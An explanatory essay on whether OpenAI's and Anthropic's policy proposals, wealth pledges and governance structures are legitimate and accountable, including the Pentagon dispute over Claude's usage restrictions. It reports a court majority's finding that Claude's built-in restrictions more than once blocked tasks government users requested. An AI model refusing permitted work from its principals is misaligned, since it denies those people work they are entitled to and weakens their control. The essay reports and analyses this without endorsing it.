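# Legitimacy and accountability of AI companies' own proposals for social policy and for their internal governance

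## What AI companies propose, what they decide themselves, and why it is disputed

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, have taken up work that people usually associate with governments. They publish plans for taxing and sharing the wealth that AI may create, and they set aside large blocks of their own stock for public purposes. They also write unusual rules about who may appoint their directors, and they defend those rules as serving humanity as well as investors.

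Two American companies have done all of this, and most of the argument is about them. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help pay for its research, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business. The seven founders of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, left OpenAI about five years ago because they wanted a company that put safety more clearly first, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026).

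Anthropic and OpenAI are both very large companies. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion. OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a stock listing in 2026, saying that AI safety had to come first, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026). By December, OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027 and seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

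### Advice, gifts and control

AI companies advise governments on social policy, distribute their own wealth, and decide who controls them. People often defend or attack one of these activities with reasons that apply only to another.

Advising governments is the most familiar practice, since every large industry does it. On April 6, 2026, OpenAI published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", a 13-page paper. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that its ideas range from shorter workweeks to a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens. OpenAI's announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), offered the ideas as a starting point for others to "choose among through the democratic process". The company invited comments, received more than 400, and promised research grants of up to $100,000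 for work that builds on the paper.

Legislatures are free to ignore a company's policy advice, but offering it can give the company agenda-setting power, which is power over the options people discuss rather than the one they choose. Some of OpenAI's ideas are already under discussion. WBOC reported that by June Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders to talk about a plan for the public to own part of the AI companies, though the meeting does not show which of them was setting the other's agenda.

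A company can give away its wealth without a legislature's approval. On October 18, 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to its stockholders' approval, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At the price on the first day of trading, those shares are worth a little under $90 billion. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions two possible uses, "large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct distributions to specific populations". A donation to a medical charity is ordinary philanthropy. Regular payments to workers who lost their jobs to AI would look much more like a benefits program, except that a company would decide who qualifies. This can be called private quasi-governance, meaning decisions by a private company that work like public rules or public spending for people who never chose the company to make them. Whether the fund becomes an example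 depends on what Anthropic does with the money.

A company's choice of who controls it gets less attention than its advice and gifts but probably matters more, because the people in control decide on both, as well as on the AI systems themselves. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints every director of the commercial company and can replace any of them at any time. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, picks four of the seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Voters did not elect the Foundation's directors or Anthropic's trustees, but public officials played some part in OpenAI's arrangement, which the company settled after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

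In practice the three overlap. When Anthropic published its proposals on jobs and income, it also announced $350 million of its own spending. In its paper, OpenAI recommended that other frontier companies adopt a form of governance much like its own. The distinctions still matter, as two plans for transferring company stock show. According to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Altman has suggested filling a public wealth fund through a yearly tax on companies valued above a set threshold, which would each hand over stock worth 2.5% of their market value. Two years of that tax would move about as much stock as Anthropic has committed to its fund. But lawmakers would set the tax rate and the public would own the shares, whereas Anthropic set the percentage for its own plan and wholly owns the entity that holds the shares.

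### How a company is normally controlled

An ordinary corporation belongs to its shareholders. A share usually carries a claim on the company's profits and value (its "economic rights") and a vote. Shareholders use their votes to elect a board of directors, which appoints, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive who runs the company. The chief executive therefore answers to the board, and the board answers to the shareholders. Nobody in this chain represents customers or people whose jobs the company's products may replace.

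A board's formal right to dismiss a chief executive can give it less power than it appears to. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recalls. The board headed a nonprofit and shareholders did not choose its members, yet investors still strongly influenced the outcome.

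Companies can also separate voting power from ownership by issuing classes of stock with different rights. Suppose a company has 100 shares with one vote each, and its founder owns 10 of them, giving the founder 10% of the votes. If the founder's shares are instead put in a special class with ten votes each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, a majority, while still owning only 10% of the company. This is called dual-class stock, and it has become common. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with roughly 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

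Large investors have fought dual-class stock for years. Its defenders can point to another of Ritter's findings, that technology companies with dual-class stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class fell slightly behind. But the good returns may come from the companies themselves and owe little to the voting rules, because the companies that investors most want to own are best placed to insist on such terms. Stock returns also don't measure how anyone other than shareholders fared.

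Anthropic has separated voting power from economic rights about as far as possible. One of its five classes of stock is a single share, held by a company that the seven founders own. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no economic rights. Another class has full economic rights but no votes except where the law requires them.

Both OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies, but the law requires their directors to consider more than shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes this duty as balancing stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit stated in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter defines that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term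 benefit of humanity.

The duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance profit against other interests does not specify how much weight each should get, so directors who lean toward profit and directors who lean toward caution could both claim to be fulfilling it. The status also changes whom directors must consider without changing who elects them. Anthropic's directors plausibly have to take into account the interests of workers displaced by AI systems, but this does not give those workers a vote.

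A private company sells its shares by negotiation to investors it chooses. Once it lists on a stock exchange, anyone with the money can buy them. A company's first sale of shares to the public is its initial public offering, or IPO. In the United States, the company must first file a registration statement describing its finances, risks and governance with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on June 1, 2026, published its filing on October 26, and began trading on November 19. It could not sell shares to the public until the registration took effect. The SEC's role is to ensure that investors get the information they need. It does not judge whether the company is a good investment or whether its governance serves the public, and Anthropic's filing states on its cover that the SEC has neither approved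 nor disapproved the shares.

Listing on a stock exchange makes a company disclose more, which helps outsiders. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law who has studied OpenAI's structure, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little. Listing also brings in new owners who watch the share price daily and want profits, and Huamani notes that Anthropic now faces this pressure.

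Normally those new owners would get votes to go with their money. At Anthropic the public's shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, however many there are, and Anthropic warns buyers in its filing that they generally cannot change the outcome of stockholder votes. Governance specialists call this sort of protection insulation. It shields a board from investors who might press it to cut corners for profit, and there is an obvious case for that at a company that thinks its product could be catastrophic. But removing that pressure does not by itself make the board answer to the public.

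### The dispute

The companies' case rests largely on timing. Anthropic thinks AI could become a general substitute for human labor but says it cannot forecast how quickly. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats that uncertainty as a reason to prepare for several outcomes now, since help that a government designs during a crisis may come too late. OpenAI argues that gradual changes to existing policy will not be enough, and cites the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when Americans built new public institutions for an industrial economy. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, goes further and says the company has "a dual responsibility to understand those effects and to act on them".

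OpenAI leaves the choice among its ideas to democratic politics, and Anthropic writes that voluntary action by companies is no substitute for a government response.

Some people outside the industry accept a good part of this. Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, suspects that big technology companies' proposals will mostly serve the companies themselves, yet he found OpenAI's paper more ambitious than anything policymakers had produced, and he blames politicians for offering so little. Soribel Feliz, who advised the US Senate on technology, agrees that American institutions are falling behind, but not that nobody else was thinking about it. She attended nine Senate forums on AI in 2023 and 2024 and told Goldman that all of this had come up there. She thinks institutions lack the means to carry the ideas out, and that another document naming them does little to provide those means.

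The critics make two complaints, and they are worth separating because a company could answer one and still be exposed to the other.

One objection is that the companies do not mean what they propose. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, calls OpenAI's paper marketing copy presented as policy. His best evidence is a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits of frontier models and reports of dangerous incidents. OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied the governor, who vetoed it. OpenAI's 2026 paper then recommended auditing regimes and incident reporting. Salvaggio acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to a single state making the rules, or to the details of the bill. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, similarly argues that changes this large need years of political work, and that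 a company that publishes the ideas without doing that work is providing cover for having no regulation.

When Anthropic explained its donation to an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards, it argued that effective regulation "means more scrutiny of companies like ours". This partly answers such suspicions, since a company that asks for rules that bind it is not asking for favors. But large companies sometimes find it easier than small rivals to comply with rules, which weakens the argument.

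The other complaint is that companies that stand to profit from a policy settlement should not draft it, however sincere their staff are. Lucia Velasco, an economist who used to lead AI policy at a United Nations office, told Goldman that OpenAI is "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". She does not think this is a reason to dismiss the paper, and she says that governments are behind. But she worries that the conversation might end with the company that started it.

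Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, Fortune (2026) reported, which weakens the suspicion that they are motivated by money. But giving away their wealth does not reduce their joint hold on the controlling vote. According to Lichtenberg, each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in that vote.

The underlying dispute is about what gives the companies the right to do these things and whom they answer to. The first question concerns legitimacy, which is the right to make decisions that others have reason to accept, whether or not they do. The second concerns accountability, which exists only where a forum, such as a court, a regulator, an electorate or a board, can make a company explain its conduct, judge the explanation, and impose consequences if it falls short.

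## What legitimacy means when the decision-maker is a private company

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. The paper notes that disputes over the legitimacy of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are about whether it has the right to do what it does, and rarely about public opinion. Arguments over the legitimacy of AI companies are also mostly normative, so an opinion poll would not settle them.

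"Managing Legitimacy", a 1995 article by the sociologist Mark Suchman, gives an influential definition of legitimacy in the descriptive sense. An organization is legitimate when people generally perceive its actions as desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of their society. They may do so because the organization serves their interests, because they morally approve of it, or because they take it for granted and can't picture an alternative. Organizations can try to win this acceptance. A popular donation might make an AI company more legitimate in Suchman's sense within a week, without changing what the company has a right to decide.

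Having the right to decide is also different from deciding well. According to Buchanan and Keohane, a legitimate institution gives people reasons to follow its rules whether or not they like each one. In their example, a club member who has agreed to follow the rules has a reason to follow even a rule she thinks is useless. If an AI company withholds a dangerous model and the decision turns out to be wise, the public has reason to be glad. But the public has reason to accept the company's next decision only if something about the company or how it decides gives it the right to make such decisions.

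### Where a right to decide could come from

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished two sources of democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the participation of the people subject to a decision, either directly or through representatives they chose. Output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve people's problems. Vivien Schmidt, another scholar of the EU, later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between participation and results. It depends on whether decision-makers work competently and openly, hear from the people affected, and answer for what they do. More output legitimacy can partly make up for less input legitimacy, since people may accept having little say if the results are good. Schmidt argued that an open and orderly process cannot make a body legitimate if nobody chose it and it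 delivers nothing, but that a secretive or corrupt process can undermine the legitimacy that good results would otherwise bring.

When the companies argue for acting early, before governments are ready, they are claiming output legitimacy, which comes from good results rather than from participation in the decision. Unver's *From Technocracy to Democracy* finds that AI governance more widely, including EU law, also tends to put efficiency and accuracy ahead of participation.

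Scharpf and Schmidt had governments in mind, while Buchanan and Keohane wrote for institutions that make rules without being governments, such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund. They wanted a standard less demanding than full justice, partly because people disagree about what justice requires and partly because progress toward justice requires working institutions. They also rejected global democracy as the test because no world electorate exists.

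Their standard first requires minimal moral acceptability, which means the institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. It must also provide a benefit people could not otherwise get. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching would not be too burdensome. Finally, it needs institutional integrity, which it loses if its conduct departs egregiously from its own procedures and goals. Their example is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food program, which let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil under sanctions to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the most damning charge was that the UN's overseers had not followed their own procedures.

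By that measure, it is fair to question OpenAI's integrity, because it opposed a California bill requiring outside audits and later recommended audits itself. But one episode is well short of the pattern that Buchanan and Keohane describe.

The last part of the standard is openness to revision. People disagree about what an institution is for and who should judge it, so it must give outsiders the means to challenge its goals and even the terms of its accountability. It must also justify its more controversial policies in public. Outsiders can tell whether an institution answers their questions, even though they often can't tell whether it is effective. Buchanan and Keohane therefore presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information needed to judge it. They treat the other criteria as matters of degree, so an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy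 the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them.

There is some basis for applying this standard to a company, since Keohane himself adapted it to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics. But the standard also presumes that an institution is illegitimate unless democratic states continue to consent to it. States created the WTO by treaty, whereas they only register companies, which is much weaker consent. Accepting a company's charter does not mean agreeing that it should decide how to compensate displaced workers. Defenders can answer that legislatures are free to forbid what the companies do and have mostly chosen not to. That is some evidence of consent if a legislature has considered the matter, but very little if it hasn't.

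### Whether a company needs legitimacy at all

Many people would say that none of this applies to a business. A bakery, for example, doesn't need a mandate to set its prices. It has to obey the law, and customers who dislike its prices can go elsewhere.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson challenged that view of business in *Private Government* (2017), a book about the workplace. She argued that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with penalties, as employers do every day. This government is private when the people under it have no say in how it runs and no standing to demand a justification. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in the same book that workers can quit, and that employers who compete for staff cannot treat them however they like. Anderson did not think the freedom to leave was enough, because a dictator who lets his subjects emigrate is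 still a dictator.

Her argument covers AI companies' own employees and, with some stretching, their users, who must follow the terms of service or lose access. It does not cover a translator whose job a model replaces, because nobody at the company gives her orders. To include the translator, critics need a principle based on how a company's power affects people. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, offered one to a US Senate committee in 2023, in testimony reproduced in P2P Foundation's *AI as a Subject of Democratic Governance*. She held that power which significantly affects other people's opportunities, welfare and liberties always needs "social and political legitimization". In her view, laws, professional standards, shared norms and, less than many economists imagine, markets all help provide this legitimacy, so the bakery easily meets her standard without a vote on every decision.

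The all-affected principle, which is stricter, gives everyone affected by a decision a say in making it. Erman and Furendal's *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* relies on a version of this principle, under which AI governance is democratic to the extent that the people affected have a direct or indirect say on equal terms.

The scope of the all-affected principle is hard to settle, because nobody can list the people a decision will affect before knowing what the decision is, and the options depend on who is deciding. The political philosopher Robert Goodin reasoned from this in 2007 that a strict reading would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. AI makes the problem acute, since a model released in San Francisco can put someone in Manila out of work. Handing the decision to the US Congress would not help that worker, who does not elect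 it. Buchanan and Keohane raise the same concern about democracies in general, which tend to disregard foreigners' interests.

Some theorists would instead give a say only to people whom a decision binds, as a law binds the residents of a country. That keeps the electorate manageable but leaves out every bystander, including the translator. A compromise is to base what people are owed on the size of the effect, though somebody still has to judge which effects are grave. A public explanation might be enough for small effects, while grave effects that people cannot escape would call for a say through representatives.

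If AI decisions do need democratic backing, Erman and Furendal think AI companies can help supply it only indirectly. In their terms, a "democratic agent" decides on behalf of other people because those people authorized it, either by electing it or through a body they elected. AI companies lack this authorization, even if they faithfully pass on citizens' concerns. A company could still be an "agent of democracy", which strengthens values such as transparency, inclusion and deliberation in its own decisions, provided its commitment is more than an attempt to win customers' trust. That may make democratic control easier to build later, but it is not itself democratic control.

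The obvious way around the objection is for a state to delegate a public task to a private body, as states sometimes do. The Geneva Conventions, for example, give the International Committee of the Red Cross the task of monitoring humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal think delegation is open to bodies with moral authority, which comes from a mission people generally regard as good, and possibly to those whose authority comes from expertise. They think the chances are bleak for companies whose power comes from the market. Neither of the two leading AI companies has got far toward such a delegation. The attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI permitted it to restructure, but did not appoint it to decide anything for the public. Anthropic's registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission is even further from a delegation, because it concerns disclosure to investors.

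### When influence becomes authority

An economist needs no mandate to try to persuade a senator, because persuasion gives the economist no authority over anyone. How much a company has to justify therefore depends on where the line between influence and authority falls.

A company has influence over a matter when its arguments or offers change what other people choose, but the choice remains theirs. It has the kind of authority that needs legitimacy when its decision settles the matter for other people, without further choice by them or their representatives, and they cannot reasonably avoid the result. A bakery that sets its own prices does not have this authority, because customers can shop elsewhere. Neither does a lobbyist who drafts a law, even if people cannot avoid the law, because a legislature chose to pass it.

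Legitimacy here applies to more than ruling, which in Buchanan and Keohane's definition involves issuing rules and trying to get people to follow them. A company that releases a dangerous system gives the public no rule to follow. Requiring legitimacy only for rule-making would therefore leave out some of the industry's most consequential decisions.

Both conditions are matters of degree, so some cases will be hard to judge. A legislature may formally choose a policy while depending on the companies for nearly everything it knows about the subject. The law can also turn influence into something close to authority. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that follow certain technical standards are presumed to have complied with the corresponding legal duties. The standards are formally voluntary, but Unver argues that they work as regulation in practice, and that industry and technical experts dominate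 the bodies that write them.

### A tax plan and a cash payment

A company that publishes a tax plan exercises influence. Altman's proposed tax, payable in company shares, would take effect only if lawmakers enacted it, so the plan needs no mandate and most of Buchanan and Keohane's criteria don't apply to it. Input legitimacy still matters, but it applies to the lawmakers and how they heard from others. Erman and Furendal warn against judging AI governance only by its outcomes, because this takes the agenda as given and ignores who set it. An output standard covers only whether the tax is good, while under an input standard it matters whether unions, small firms and taxpayers had a comparable chance to put their own ideas forward. Whether this makes company policy papers objectionable is a separate question.

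One detail of OpenAI's proposal is closer to the boundary between influence and authority. In the passage Gardels quotes, the company wants policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to provide the public wealth fund's initial capital. The companies would have influence if legislators consulted them and then decided, but they would have authority if the fund could start only on terms they accepted, because they could then veto a public institution.

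Paying cash to a group that the company selects, as Anthropic's new fund might do, is harder to classify. Nobody has to take the money, and a person left out is no worse off than before, so on a small scale this is a gift, and donors may choose whom they help. But Buchanan and Keohane count attaching benefits to compliance as a way of ruling, so a payment that lasts only while recipients retrain, or stay out of work, would govern their conduct to some extent. And if a region came to rely on the payments, or a government cut its own program because the company's existed, people could no longer ignore the company's choice of who qualifies.

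Such a program might do very well on output legitimacy, especially if the realistic alternative is no help at all. It fails on input legitimacy because neither the recipients nor the people left out chose the rules. Published criteria and a right of appeal would improve throughput legitimacy, but the company would still have written the criteria.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, speaks of a responsibility to act on AI's economic effects. Buchanan and Keohane call it "duty dumping" to assume that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources and no one else is acting. A company that helped cause the harm has a better reason to pay. But a duty to pay does not include a right to decide who deserves the money, and the company could fulfil the duty by giving the money to a public body.

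### Releasing a dangerous model

A company comes closest to exercising authority over the public when it decides whether to release a dangerous model, even though it gives the public no orders. If no law requires outside approval, the company's choice is final. A hospital patient cannot opt out of the consequences if criminals use the model to attack the hospital's computers. Withholding the model also affects outsiders, because some could have used it to find and fix security weaknesses in their own systems.

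In 2026, Anthropic deployed a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought against the government, the company briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model. It later gave government partners access. The briefings informed people who answer to voters, which is better than secrecy. But briefing officials doesn't by itself give them a say, and the company still chose who got the model and when.

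On an output standard, the company has a reasonable case for making the decision itself because it knows the model best. But it also earns money from releasing models, which gives it a conflict of interest. On an input standard, the people who bear the risk should have some say through representatives. On a comparative benefit standard, the answer depends on the alternatives. If no public body is competent to decide, letting the company decide alone may be the best option available, but the company loses that defense once such a body exists or could readily be created. A company that lobbied against creating one would also have trouble using its absence as a defense.

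Openness to revision is also difficult for a private company, because outsiders need evidence to judge its reasoning and some of that evidence could help attackers. A body with access to secret material could review the evidence, but most of the public would have to trust the reviewers.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

In a dispute over military use of Claude, Anthropic and the US government each accused the other of exceeding its rights. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's usage policy for the military ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. The company thought Claude was not reliable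 enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it.

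The government defended this on democratic grounds. Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026) makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. He argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". In his view, the people who set the terms of war should be those most accountable to the public. Anthropic did not dispute the government's authority, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

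The refusal did not amount to a veto, because the military had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic as much, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was about to complete the move for its classified work. A seller that limits what it will sell has influence, but not authority, over a buyer who can go elsewhere. Thayer's point about dependence still has some force, because the government allowed six months for the transition, and a buyer in the middle of a military operation may not have that long. If only one company could supply a vital capability, its refusal would be very close to a veto.

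The form of the restriction also matters, because the buyer can weigh a fixed limit before signing a contract. According to a Pentagon official's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Under that arrangement, the company would decide on particular operations. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

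The standards lead to different conclusions in this case. Input legitimacy favors the government on how the military fights, because voters elected the president, not Amodei. Minimal moral acceptability can support a refusal to take part in mass surveillance even when an elected government asks for it, because a democratic mandate does not override basic rights. It is less clear who should judge whether a lawful use would violate those rights. A company can reasonably make that judgment about its own conduct, and declining to sell requires nothing more. It would need a much stronger claim to authority to impose its judgment on a government that had no other supplier.

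The government's treatment of Anthropic was a separate decision, and an elected official's right to choose suppliers does not include a right to punish critics. Two courts ruled on that treatment under different statutes and disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process beforehand. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Two days after writing it, the same official told Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own vendors but objected to the much broader penalties.

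On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not the company's views on regulation, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that a company does not become a supply chain risk under the statute merely by being "honest and upfront" in enforcing its restrictions (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling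 was still in effect that day.

The two courts thus reached opposite judgments about the government's process, or throughput. The briefs filed in the appeal heavily favored Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google, while Thayer's institute filed the only one for the government. This support is evidence of legitimacy in Suchman's sense among a fairly select group, but it does not show which side was right.

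On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive.

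## What the companies ask governments to do about jobs, income and wealth

Altman published a plan for sharing AI's wealth in March 2021, five years before OpenAI did, and his is still the more specific of the two. In an essay called "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman (2021) predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labor toward zero, so that most wealth would be in companies and land. He proposed a yearly 2.5% tax on large companies, payable in shares, and a 2.5% tax on private land, payable in dollars. An American Equity Fund would distribute the proceeds to every citizen over 18.

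He valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, assumed that both would double in ten years, and subtracted 15% for the effect of the tax. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, close to the $13,500 he gave. The tax on land would provide more than a third of the money.

Altman also suggested a constitutional amendment to stop voters from repeatedly raising their own payments, and a test based on American revenue to cover companies that moved abroad. The full rate would apply only after the economy had grown by half. He did not say whether the shares would carry votes, which matters because a company paying 2.5% a year would hand over about 22% of its stock within a decade.

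A year later, Altman spoke at a seminar held by GovAI, a research organization, which published the transcript as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). He told the audience to take his technological predictions seriously, but said his economic and policy ones were "probably bad". He still stood by the idea to "make everybody an owner". OpenAI kept that idea in 2026 but left out the numbers.

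### Anthropic's list of other people's ideas

In *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025), Anthropic sorted nine groups of policy ideas, most of them from outside economists and think tanks, by how severely AI disrupts the labor market. The ideas suited to almost any scenario include subsidies of $10,000 a year to employers that create trainee positions. If wages and jobs fell measurably, governments might add taxes on computing and a program for displaced workers, which would cost perhaps $700 million a year at first. Wealth funds with stakes in AI, a value-added tax and a low-rate tax on business wealth are meant only for the fastest changes.

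Anthropic wrote that these ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions. It did endorse one, faster permits for data centers and power lines, which it said it had always favored. Faster permits would help its business. It also said taxes on computing deserved serious study, even though they would cut its revenue.

Politicians have already ignored the disclaimer. According to a summary of Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Anthropic "proposed" national wealth funds with stakes in AI, which is almost the exact wording of a heading in Anthropic's list. A company can therefore bring an idea to Congress without having to defend it.

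### OpenAI's twenty ideas

OpenAI changed direction in its April 2026 paper. Its previous economic blueprint, published in January 2025, had concentrated on infrastructure and light regulation (InvestmentNews, *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*). OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists the new proposals in a line each. Eleven concern the economy, and nine concern safety and oversight.

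The public wealth fund is the most ambitious of these proposals. It would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to all citizens, including those who own no investments. OpenAI does not say how large the fund should be, who would run it, or whether the shares it holds would carry votes. Gardels notes that OpenAI also does not specify the seed money.

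Other proposals have been more specific about ownership. In 2018, the People's Policy Project's *Social Wealth Fund for America* proposed giving every American one share in a national fund. People could not sell their share, which would pay a dividend every year.

OpenAI's case for changing taxes begins with Social Security, which depends on payroll taxes and would lose revenue if AI shifted income from wages to profits. The top federal rate is 37% on income from work and 20% on capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares), while companies pay 21% on their profits, according to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026). In its paper, quoted by CFO Dive, OpenAI suggests that lawmakers could raise taxes on capital gains "at the top", on corporate income or on "sustained AI-driven returns", and could explore taxes "related to automated labor".

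OpenAI's proposal gives no rates and no way of collecting the money, as PYMNTS observed in *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. The tax base is also vague. If a bank uses AI in every department, both the bank and the tax authority would have trouble working out which of its profits are AI-driven. In 2021 Altman warned that companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore, and he preferred a tax payable in shares for that reason. The options OpenAI named in 2026 include taxes on corporate income but not his share tax.

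OpenAI wants governments to encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour week "with no loss in pay" while keeping output constant, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*. Compared with a 40-hour week, that means 25% more pay and 25% more output per hour. Workers would therefore receive the whole gain from AI as free time. Employers and unions would decide whether to run the trials, and an employer could still cut a fifth of its staff instead.

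For people out of work, OpenAI proposes cash, training vouchers and more flexible unemployment benefits, as The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports. Payments would begin automatically when economic indicators crossed set thresholds, and end when conditions improved. OpenAI leaves the thresholds for others to set. It also wants workers to keep their health and retirement benefits when they change jobs, and it wants more paid work in childcare, elder care and teaching.

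The "Right to AI" would treat access to AI as essential infrastructure, somewhat like electricity, with free or cheap versions for everyone. The proposal would cost OpenAI money if AI companies had to pay for the free versions, but if governments bought the access, OpenAI would be one of the likely sellers.

OpenAI's own commitments are small compared with these proposals. Besides its research grants, it offered a series of discussions in Washington and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. In the paper, it acknowledges a risk that the gains will concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", but it does not say how much of those gains it would give up.

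### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026), published in June, instead matches its proposals to three levels of unemployment, which are about 5%, about 10% and "unprecedented". Fortune (2026) reported that the rate was then 4.3%, so the first group of measures is meant for conditions close to the present ones.

As groundwork for all three, Anthropic wants better official statistics and a small government unit to track AI's effects across the economy. It wants AI companies, including itself, to be required to report how customers use their systems and what happens to workers. It also wants states to replace the computer systems that pay unemployment benefits, which took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic.

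At 5%, the main proposal is to give every American a capital account. The federal government already opens investment accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to everyone of working age. Holders could withdraw money to retrain or relocate. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, which track the wider stock market, but Anthropic would let them hold shares in AI companies.

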